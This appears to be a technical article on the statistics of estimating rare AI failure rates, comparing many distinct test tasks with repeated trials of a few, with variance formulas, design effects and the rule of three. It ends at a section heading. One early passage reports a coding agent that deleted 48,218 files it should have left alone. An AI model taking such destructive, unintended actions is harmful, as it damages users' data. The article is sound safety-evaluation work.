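# Repeated trials versus distinct tasks when estimating rare AI failure rates

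## What is being estimated, and two ways to spend a test budget

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its uses that end in some specified bad outcome. Evaluators estimate it before release by giving the system tasks, grading each attempt and counting the failures. A few hundred attempts are enough for a usable estimate of common failures. An evaluator may need thousands of attempts to see even one rare failure, and it then matters a great deal how those attempts are divided between new tasks and repeats of old ones. A budget of 10,000 attempts can cover 20 tasks run 500 times each or 10,000 tasks run once each, and the two tests support very different claims about the system in use.

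### Tasks, trials and failure probabilities

Suppose a support agent, a language model with access to a company's file storage, handles requests such as archiving an old project or freeing up space, and occasionally deletes the wrong file. A *task* is one distinct request, with the files it applies to and the rule for grading the result. A *trial*, or run, is one attempt at a task. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both terms the same way.

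Two trials of the same task can end differently because a language model's output is partly random and because its surroundings, such as a slow server or a simulated customer, can vary. Each task i has a *per-task failure probability*, p_i, the chance that a single trial of it fails. If failure means deleting the wrong file, an agent with a p_i of 0 never does so on that task, while an agent with a p_i of 0.5 does so in half of its trials on average. Repeated trials give an estimate of p_i, which can't be observed directly. For example, 12 failures in 400 trials suggest a p_i near 0.03.

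Often a detail of the task makes p_i high or low. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechRadar report, describes a developer who worked through eleven repair jobs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The first ten went smoothly. The last involved a test environment with 614 Windows folders that were links to the developer's working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 files that it should have left alone. A single run gives almost no information about p_i for that job, and the agent might have noticed the links on another attempt. But an evaluator who chose a job without linked folders and repeated it 500 times would never have seen this mistake.

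Measurements on coding tasks suggest that p_i is often close to 0 or 1. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same outcome on all five runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Repeated runs do sometimes disagree. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the model Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of those every time.

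All of this concerns failure to solve hard problems, which is common. Rare safety failures could follow a different pattern. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on these. It measured how likely individual queries were to draw harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Many queries had a small but non-zero probability of doing so, and much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

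To get from single tasks to a rate for the whole system, the evaluator needs to know which tasks the system will meet. The *deployment distribution* is that mix: for the support agent, all the requests customers will send, each kind in proportion to its frequency. The *overall failure rate*, μ, is the average of p_i over this mix. If task i makes up a share w_i of the requests, then

μ = Σ w_i p_i.

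Equivalently, μ is the chance that one trial of one randomly drawn task fails.

μ depends on the weights as much as on the probabilities. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. The first task comes up 75% of the time, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.2. The second comes up 25% of the time, and the agent succeeds at it with probability 0.8. The agent's overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, so μ is 65%. Swapping the two shares lowers μ to 35%, although the agent has not changed.

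### The fixed list and the next task

Suppose the support agent has gone through 20 test tasks, many times each, and has failed in 2.5% of all runs. That figure could estimate how often the agent fails on these 20 tasks, or how often it will fail on new tasks of the same kind. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, makes the same distinction for accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The best single estimate can be the same for both, but the uncertainty around it differs. Among the models that NIST compared, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

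Suppose that 19 of 20 tasks never fail and one fails half the time, so the failure rate across the list is 2.5%. With 500 runs of each task, an evaluator can estimate that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as anyone likes. But the failure rate for new requests depends on how common the troublesome kind of task is among all requests, and the evaluator has only one example in 20 tasks. That result is statistically compatible with a share anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Running the same 20 tasks another million times would not narrow that range. Milletarì and Kundu make the general point that even perfect knowledge of the probabilities on the tested tasks leaves uncertainty about the untested ones.

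For some purposes, the list itself is the target. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the examples of reporting a score on a well-known public test, comparing two models on a shared set of problems, and auditing a closed collection such as a bank of exam items. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems again, so the differences between problems add no sampling error.

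Safety claims are seldom of this kind. For example, the claim that "the agent deletes the wrong file in fewer than one request in a thousand" is about requests customers have not yet made. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, so the tested inputs are a tiny fraction of those the models receive in deployment. An exception would be a system used only to sort a known archive of 20 folders, because the test list and the deployment inputs would be the same.

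An evaluator who generalizes from tested tasks to untested ones has to assume something about how the tested ones were chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions, and aims to estimate the average score over that population. For a safety claim, the super-population should be the deployment distribution. But few test suites are drawn at random. Developers write tasks by hand or collect them because they are hard, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that no number of extra attempts at the same tasks corrects an unrepresentative mix.

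Some recent tests approach the ideal. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI drew a uniform sample of user turns from real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply to each, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did much the same with roughly 100,000 public conversations, taking one new reply per conversation from each of five models (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). With that many conversations, one bad reply corresponds to a rate of about 0.001% for each model.

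### One budget, two designs

The running example keeps the support agent and gives it a simple, invented pattern of failure. In 1% of the tasks it will meet, something about the files trips it up (linked folders, perhaps), and it then deletes the wrong file half the time. Call these tasks fragile. On the other 99% it never fails. So p_i is 0.5 for fragile tasks and 0 for the rest, and

μ = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

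The evaluator knows none of this and has 10,000 runs to find out.

- **Design A** draws 20 tasks at random from the deployment distribution and runs each 500 times.
- **Design B** draws 10,000 tasks at random from the same distribution and runs each once.

Design A is attractive because each new task for an agent needs an environment, a grader and preferably a worked solution to prove that the task is possible, whereas another run of an old task needs only computing time. Zhou and colleagues note that in coding evaluations, verified problems are expensive compared with the model's attempts. Short task lists are also normal practice. Anthropic advises teams that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start, because early changes to an agent have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. That advice is sound for detecting whether an agent has improved, but it does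 not apply to bounding the rate of a rare failure, partly because tasks chosen for past failures are not a random sample.

Both designs use 10,000 runs, and any given run has a 0.5% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is 50 in each. In both, the evaluator estimates μ by dividing failures by runs. Any reason to trust one result more than the other must therefore come from some other difference between the designs.

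Runs are *independent* when learning the result of one leaves the odds for the others unchanged. This is true of Design B but not Design A. If the first run in Design B ends with a deleted file, the second run uses a fresh task and still has a 0.5% chance of failing. If the first run in Design A ends that way, the task must be fragile, because only fragile tasks ever fail, and the chance that the second run fails rises to 50%. A success in Design A also changes the odds for later runs, but by less. After ten successes in a row, the evaluator can be nearly certain that the remaining 490 runs of the task will succeed too, and will learn very little from them.

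Repeats are independent in the narrower sense that, once the task is fixed, its runs behave like separate tosses of one coin. Statistical models of repeated testing, including that of Milletarì and Kundu, assume this. But the evaluator wants the average failure rate across all tasks, and 500 runs of one task are still a sample of one task. Miller therefore rejects an error estimate that pools all the answers as if each came from a new question.

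### What it means for a test to understate the rate

It is tempting to say that Design A "understates" the failure rate. The word can mean several things, and one of them is false.

An estimate is *biased* low if its average over many repetitions of the whole test, with newly drawn tasks each time, falls below the true value. As long as the evaluator draws tasks at random, neither Design A nor Design B is biased, because the estimates from both average exactly 0.5%.

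A single evaluator gets one result, however, and not the average. What Design A produces depends almost entirely on how many fragile tasks happen to be among the 20:

| Fragile tasks among the 20 | Chance of this | Failure rate the test gives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0% |
| One | 16.5% | about 2.5% |
| Two or more | 1.7% | about 5% or higher |

With Design A, the evaluator sees no failures more than 80% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the result is at least about five times the true rate. The result can't be close to 0.5%, because even one fragile task contributes around 250 failures. The typical result is therefore too low, but occasional large overestimates raise the average to the true rate. Design B will contain about 100 fragile tasks, about half of which will fail on their single run, and its result will be between roughly 0.36% and 0.64% about 95% of the time.

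Learning about risks from experience is much like testing with Design A. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes physicians who behave as if they underweight rare harms, especially when their experience is limited, because a small sample is unlikely to include a rare event.

A low result would do less damage if the evaluator reported an accurate margin of error with it. For safety purposes, the useful margin is an *upper confidence bound*. This is a figure calculated from the test results by a procedure that, over many repetitions, gives a figure below the true rate at most a stated share of the time, usually 5%. The guarantee applies to the procedure, so it does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the figure from a particular test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains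 that for confidence intervals in general, the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. The usual formulas assume that the observations are independent.

Design A breaks that assumption. In 82% of tests, none of the 20 tasks is fragile, and a formula for 10,000 independent runs without a failure gives an upper bound of about 0.03%, when the true rate is some seventeen times higher. A 95% upper bound should fall below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. When one task is fragile, the ordinary two-sided 95% interval runs from about 2.2% to 2.8%, entirely above the true rate. The complaint against Design A is fully justified in the sense that these intervals are too narrow for what the evaluator knows. Strictly speaking, the fault lies in the analysis, because a correct interval for 20 tasks would be very wide and the evaluator would see how little the test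 had settled.

Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with two rats and ten measurements on each. Treating the measurements as 20 independent values gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2 for the population mean, while treating each rat as the unit gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4.

The distortion is milder where failures are common, but it remains. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set of 99. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty and 20 runs of each, the pooled standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's sampling uncertainty) was 0.025, compared with 0.073 when the calculation accounted for which runs came from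 the same task. As they added runs of the same 20 tasks, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, while the other still included the uncertainty that comes from having only 20 tasks.

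## How uncertainty divides between tasks and trials

Designs A and B both give 0.5% on average, but individual results from Design A vary much more. In any such test, some of the variation comes from which tasks were drawn and some from chance in the individual trials. Running the same tasks again reduces only the variation from the trials.

### The variance formula

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from the deployment distribution, runs each m times, and scores a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The estimate of μ is the average of all nm scores, which equals the average of the n task averages.

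Variance measures scatter as the average squared distance from the mean, and the square root of an estimate's variance is its standard error. Two variances matter here:

- The *between-task variance*, σ_b², is the variance of p_i across tasks. It is zero if every task has the same failure probability.
- The *within-task variance*, σ_w², is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) across tasks. A single trial with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain.

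The *law of total variance* connects them: the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Here the groups are tasks, and the quantity is the average score over m trials of one task. For task i, that score has mean p_i. Its variance is p_i(1 − p_i)/m, because the m trials are independent once the task is fixed. For a randomly drawn task, therefore,

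Var(task average) = σ_b² + σ_w²/m.

Averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides this by n:

Var(estimate) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm).

In the running example, where 1% of tasks fail half the time, the average of p_i² is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and subtracting μ² = 0.000025 gives σ_b² = 0.002475. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is also 0.01 × 0.25, so σ_w² = 0.0025. The two add up to 0.004975, which is μ(1 − μ), the variance of one trial of one random task. Any pattern of failure with the same μ gives the same sum, though the division between the two parts can differ.

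For Design A, with 20 tasks and 500 trials of each, the variance is

0.002475/20 + 0.0025/10,000 = 0.00012375 + 0.00000025 = 0.000124,

and the standard error is 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. The draw of tasks accounts for 99.8% of the variance. For Design B both parts have a divisor of 10,000, so the variance is 0.0000004975 and the standard error is 0.07 percentage points, about one sixteenth as large.

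Almost all of Design A's repeats add little precision. If the evaluator ran each of the 20 tasks only once, the standard error would be 1.58 points. The other 9,980 runs bring it down to 1.11, where it would stay however many more runs were added on the same tasks.

### Splitting a fixed budget

If the total number of runs, N = nm, is fixed, the second term of the formula is σ_w²/N however the evaluator divides the runs. Only the first term, σ_b²/n, depends on the division, and it shrinks as n grows, so the best division is one trial on each of as many tasks as possible. If all tasks had the same failure probability, σ_b² would be zero and every division would be equally good. One trial per task is therefore never worse, as long as running a new task takes no more resources than repeating an old one.

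For the running example, 10,000 runs give these results:

| Tasks | Trials of each | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 1.11 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.17 | 1,826 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.09 | 6,678 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 10,000 |

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, make the same argument for tests of AI agents. They calculate that, with 400 runs in total, 100 tasks with 4 trials each give a 68% lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 trials each. This assumes that the between-task variance σ_b² is five times the within-task variance σ_w², a larger ratio than they measured for any agent. Even with the smallest between-task share of variance in their data, the standard error would still be about 61% lower with 100 tasks.

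They also point out that the rule has a practical limit, because once an evaluator has used every available task, only more trials can reduce the variance.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the between-task share of the variance:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

ρ is also the ordinary correlation between the outcomes of two trials of the same task. A repeat is as informative as a new task when ρ = 0 and adds no information when ρ = 1, because every task then either always fails or never does. In the running example, ρ is 0.002475/0.004975, or about 0.50.

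When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that a task that failed on one trial will fail again on the next. The exact probability is μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is close to ρ when μ is tiny. In the running example, this probability is exactly 50%.

Writing V for the total μ(1 − μ), and substituting ρV for σ_b² and (1 − ρ)V for σ_w², turns the variance formula into

Var(estimate) = (V/nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

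The first factor is the variance of an estimate from nm independent runs. The second, the *design effect*, is how many times larger the variance becomes when the runs are taken in batches of m from the same task. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would provide the same precision.

For Design A, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.4975, or about 249, so its 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. As the number of repeats per task, m, grows, this equivalent number approaches an upper limit of n/ρ, which is 20/0.4975 = 40.2. Treating Design A's runs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.07 points, the same as for Design B, which is too small for Design A by a factor of √249, or about 16.

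The loss of precision depends on both ρ and m, so heavy repetition can greatly reduce precision even when ρ is low. With ρ = 0.01 and 500 trials per task, the design effect is about 6, and 10,000 runs give about as much precision as 1,670 independent runs.

The standard error is also a poor guide to Design A because the usual interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate suits results that cluster symmetrically around the true rate, and Design A's results do not. The evaluator also has to estimate σ_b² and σ_w² from data. When nothing fails, both estimates are zero, and so is the calculated standard error. The formula is useful for choosing a design before the test, but it can't provide a bound on the failure rate when the test produces no failures.

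### Where the method comes from

Other fields met this problem long before anyone tested language models. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test many people on a short list of words, treat only the people as a sample, and then draw conclusions about words in general. The design effect comes from survey sampling, where interviewing 20 people in each of 50 villages usually gives a less precise picture of a country than interviewing 1,000 people scattered across it, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. Zhou and colleagues trace their calculation to generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement that divides the error in a test score among sources such as the questions and the occasion.

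Miller derives how uncertainty divides between tasks and trials for language models. He writes the score on a question as the model's average score on that question plus random noise, and applies the law of total variance to the two parts. He then asks how much an evaluator gains by sampling several answers to each question.

His example assumes that the chance of a correct answer, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-question variance is then 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution. The within-question variance is the average of x(1 − x), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so ρ as used here is 1/3. With K answers per question, the variance of the estimate is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer. Two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

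These reductions in variance are for a fixed list of questions, so they require more answers in total. If an evaluator could add questions instead, doubling their number would remove half of the variance rather than a third, and quadrupling it would remove three quarters rather than half.

If a test has the model answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), the evaluator can read the probability of the correct token directly from the model. This takes one run per question and removes the within-question variance, but leaves the between-question variance unchanged.

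Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also makes repeated answers agree, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce variance. Suppose the chance of a correct answer at normal temperature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to be right on half of the questions and wrong on the rest. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and ρ rises from 1/3 to 1. Repeated runs now give the same score, but the estimate from one answer per question is exactly as uncertain as before.

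Setting the temperature to zero can also bias the result. If the chances of success on each task are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score is 2/3 at normal temperature and 3/4 at zero. For the support agent, a test at temperature zero could show no failures on a task that the agent sometimes fails at the normal temperature, which is the one customers will encounter.

### Measurements on coding problems

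The value of repeated trials in practice depends on ρ, which an evaluator has to measure. Zhou and colleagues measured it using their repeated runs of 99 coding problems, which were the newest free ones in March 2026 on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They ran each of 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts, and the site's automatic judge graded all 15,840 programs. Their summary figures exclude two models whose settings differed from the rest.

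Across the other 14 models, the median ρ with the more detailed prompt was 0.74 (range 0.59 to 0.95). At five runs per problem, a ρ of 0.74 implies a design effect of about 4, which explains why the pooled intervals are about half as wide as they should be. When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems along with their runs, the intervals were a median of 2.05 times as wide as the pooled ones.

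GPT-4.1's results show how the different intervals arise. The model passed 59.6% of its runs, and the variance was 0.188 between problems and 0.055 within problems.

- The pooled interval treats 495 runs as independent and is 8.6 percentage points wide.
- The interval for performance on new problems of the same kind is 18.2 points wide.
- The interval for performance on these 99 problems alone is 4.1 points wide.

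For the fixed task list, the pooled interval was too wide by a median factor of 1.96 across the models, because pooling treats stable differences in task difficulty as noise between runs.

Zhou and colleagues measured the harm more directly by simulating data resembling three of the models and counting how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true average over all possible problems. The pooled interval contained it in 60% to 72% of cases, and the interval that resampled whole problems did so in about 95%. With these wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard could not be told apart.

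They also calculated the most that repetition could reduce the variance. Going from one run per problem to infinitely many divides the variance by 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which equals 1/ρ. They call this factor the variance ceiling, and its median was 1.34. Because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 14%. The limit for individual models ranged from 2% to 23%. An evaluator could match the 14% with single runs by adding about a third more problems.

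These figures come from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues warn that higher temperatures, or more problems of medium difficulty, would increase the within-problem variance and make repeats more useful. They also say tool-using or multi-turn agents need separate measurements.

### Measurements on agents

Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for two models with web search, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ran each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times. ρ ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest of the three levels, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups.

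They use ρ to measure an agent's consistency and describe values of 0.75 or more as good. But a high ρ is not an advantage when estimating a failure rate. An agent that always deletes the wrong file on some tasks and never on others is perfectly consistent, with a ρ of 1, so repeating a task adds no information about its overall failure rate.

Their paper also contains the pooling error. One of the formulas they recommend calculates the standard error as √(μ(1 − μ)/nm), which treats all the trials as independent, although they cite Miller's warning elsewhere and give the correct variance formula a few pages later. For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, the pooled formula would give a margin of error of about ±2.4 percentage points. The interval in their results is about ±16 points, which matches a calculation from the 26 question averages. The printed results are therefore sound, but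 a reader who used the pooled formula would report a margin nearly seven times too small.

Their remark that as few as five trials per question stabilize the estimate substantially is based on the same formula. Pooling implies that running five trials instead of one would cut the standard error by 55%. At the ρ of 0.63 they measured for GPT-5 on those questions, the actual reduction is about 16%.

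Data from small coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the baseline agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the total variance, which puts ρ at about 0.66. The agent's scores in two sessions of 512 runs each differed by only 1.2 percentage points. The standard error was about 1 point for a rerun of the same tasks, but the design effect formula gives about 3 points for new tasks, even if the tasks are treated as independent draws. It is therefore easy to mistake a stable score on the same tasks for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

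Repeated trials disagree more often in some settings. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one model had mixed results over five runs on 16 of 32 scenarios, though the researchers had chosen it for its inconsistency. Voice agents are even less predictable. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) used simulated callers to test customer-service agents in 213 scenarios. For four of the agents, they used five trials per scenario to separate variance between scenarios from variance between trials. Differences between scenarios accounted for 33% to 47% of the variance in whether the agent completed the caller's task, and differences between trials accounted for the rest. For some other measures, such as whether the conversation ran to its end, scenarios accounted for almost none of the variance in most of the agents.

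Their results also show variance from grading, which the basic formula doesn't separate out. For some measures, they had a language model grade each conversation three times. For *faithfulness*, which covers whether the agent kept to company policy and to the facts, 14% to 21% of the variance came from disagreement between gradings of the same conversation. If each trial is graded only once, this noise becomes part of σ_w². More trials will average it out, but they won't correct for a grader that is consistently wrong about a task.

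Even at the lower values of ρ, new tasks are more informative than repeated trials. With a ρ of 0.33 and five trials per scenario, the design effect is 2.3, so five trials of one scenario give about as much information as one trial each of two scenarios.

### Estimating the two variances

An evaluator needs at least two trials on some tasks to separate σ_b² from σ_w². With one trial per task, the evaluator can estimate only their sum. That is enough to calculate the standard error for Design B, which runs each task once, but the evaluator needs ρ to judge whether repeats would be worthwhile.

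To estimate σ_w², Zhou and colleagues take p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) for each task, where p̂_i is the observed rate, multiply it by m/(m − 1) to correct for the small number of trials, and average over the tasks. To estimate σ_b², they take the variance of the observed rates and subtract σ_w²/m. The subtraction is necessary because observed rates differ partly through luck in the trials, even among tasks with identical p_i. (Hierarchical models estimate the same quantities by assuming a shape for the distribution of p_i.)

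Leaving out the subtraction inflates the estimate of ρ when trials are few. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues give for the between-task variance omits it, and their estimates fall as they add trials. For GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions, ρ falls from 0.686 with two trials to 0.658 with four and 0.629 with 64. They attribute the decline to regression to the mean, but the missing correction alone would produce nearly the same values, 0.685 with two trials and 0.659 with four. Their advice to run 8 to 32 or more trials per question before trusting ρ therefore results largely from the formula.

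With the correction, two or three trials per task can be enough for planning. Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ from two runs on half of their problems and compared it with the value from the other half. The average error was about 0.10, versus 0.08 when they used all five runs, so most of the error came from having only about 50 problems in each half. Successes and failures were both common in these data. A pilot of that size would probably contain no rare failures, so it could not estimate ρ for them.

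### When tasks cost more than trials

The rule of one trial per task assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one, which is rarely true for agents. Let c_p be the cost of preparing a task and c_g the cost of one run. A test with n tasks and R trials of each then costs

B = n(c_p + R c_g).

Solving for n and putting the result into the variance formula gives

Var(estimate) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)(c_p + R c_g)/B.

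Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One is σ_b² c_g R, which grows with R because money spent on repeats is no longer available for tasks. The other is σ_w² c_p/R, which shrinks because repeats reduce the noise on each expensive task. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at

R* = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_g)).

Zhou and colleagues give this formula for coding tests. Repeats are worth more when tasks cost a lot compared with runs, and when trials of the same task often give different results. Because of the square root, a hundredfold rise in the relative cost of a task justifies only ten times as many repeats.

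Suppose a run of the support agent costs $1 and a new task costs $100 to prepare. The two variances in the running example are nearly equal, so R* is about √100, or 10. Design A costs 20 × ($100 + $500) = $12,000. The same money could buy any of these tests:

| Trials per task | Tasks | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 20 | 1.11 |

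Ten trials per task are better than one here, because nine extra runs cost little compared with the $100 already spent on the task. The result changes little near the best number of trials, so an evaluator doesn't need precise figures for the costs or for ρ. But 500 trials per task are far too many, since they would be the best choice only if preparing one task cost as much as about 250,000 runs.

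Even the best of these tests has a standard error as large as the failure rate it is meant to measure. At these prices, Design B would cost $1.01 million. A cheap way to produce realistic tasks would help far more than dividing the $12,000 better between tasks and trials.

For their coding problems, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per problem, R*, as 0.53 × √(c_p/c_g), where c_p is the cost of a verified problem and c_g is the cost of a run. Five runs would then be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. If problems cost ten times more than that, staying with five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the best number, and if they cost ten times less, 9% wider. Zhou and colleagues also say that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, but that figure treats the number of runs as continuous. Because runs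 come in whole numbers, the practical threshold for a second run is about twice as high. They call the formula illustrative because real costs vary from problem to problem.

### Rare failures may divide differently

These measurements all concern ordinary success and failure on tasks that the models often fail. None gives ρ for a failure that happens once in 200 or once in 10,000 uses, and there are reasons to think it could be higher or lower.

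A few of the results suggest that ρ is lower for rarer outcomes. In the coding data, four models passed more than 80% of their runs with the detailed prompt, and their values of ρ, between 0.59 and 0.66, were among the lowest. On GAIA, the lowest value came from GPT-4o on questions that it answered correctly 7% of the time. But the pattern is not consistent, because on a sample of 50 GAIA questions Qwen3 was right 13% of the time and had a ρ of 0.74. Even an outcome that occurs in 7% or 15% of runs is common by the standards of a safety claim.

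ρ probably depends more on what causes the failure than on how often it happens. If a feature of the task causes it, as the linked folders did in the developer's case, that feature is still there on a rerun and ρ may be high. If the agent makes a random slip that could happen on almost any request, ρ will be close to zero. Jones and colleagues' results on harmful output suggest a mixture of the two.

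The table below gives four patterns that all have an overall failure rate of 0.5%, with the precision of Design A in each case:

| Pattern of failure | ρ | Design A's standard error (percentage points) | Independent runs that 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 0.5% of the time | 0 | 0.07 | 10,000 |
| 10% of tasks fail 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.34 | about 420 |
| 1% of tasks fail half the time | 0.50 | 1.11 | 40 |
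| 0.5% of tasks always fail | 1 | 1.58 | 20 |

Design A is as precise as Design B only in the first row. In the second, a fragile task fails once in 20 attempts and ρ is below 0.05, yet Design A's 10,000 runs provide only as much information as about 400 independent runs. An evaluator who relies on Design A therefore has to know ρ for the failure in question, and can't estimate it from a test with few or no failures. Design B has a standard error of 0.07 points in all four rows, because with one trial per task the variance depends only on μ and the number of tasks.

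## What a record with no failures proves

Suppose the support agent gets through its whole test without deleting a wrong file. Its estimated failure rate is zero, but that doesn't prove it can never fail. The clean record does rule out a high failure rate, because an agent with a high rate would very probably have failed at least once. A test with more independent observations can rule out lower failure rates, but the number of independent observations can be far smaller than the number of runs.

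### The rule of three

Take one run on each of n randomly drawn tasks, as in Design B. Each run fails with probability μ, the runs are independent, and the chance that none fails is (1 − μ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of μ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − μ)^n = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate is any higher than this, fewer than 5% of tests will produce a clean record. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ when μ is small, so

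μ ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. It is best known from a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also credits a 1981 note by Louis. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, medical writers were discussing the rule by 1975, and drug regulators still require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

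The formula before the approximation, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the zero-failure case of the *Clopper–Pearson* bound. After k failures, that bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. The approximation is good even for small tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reports that at n = 20 the rule gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 14%.

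Other confidence levels change only the constant, which is 4.6 for 99%. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit after n trials with no failures is about 3.7/n. Two evaluators can therefore report "95%" limits for the same record that differ by almost a quarter.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, which Winkler and colleagues retell, concerns a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a serious reaction.

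Surgeons have made the same mistake with small samples. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. A clean record on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, for which the bound is 0.14%. Both figures treat the prompts as independent. Kaur also calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would get through such a test without failing:

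| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A record of no failures on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. By Kaur's calculation, halving the assumed rate from 1% to 0.5% makes such a record about 14 times as likely, while halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% makes it only 1.3 times as likely.

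### Why the usual error bars vanish

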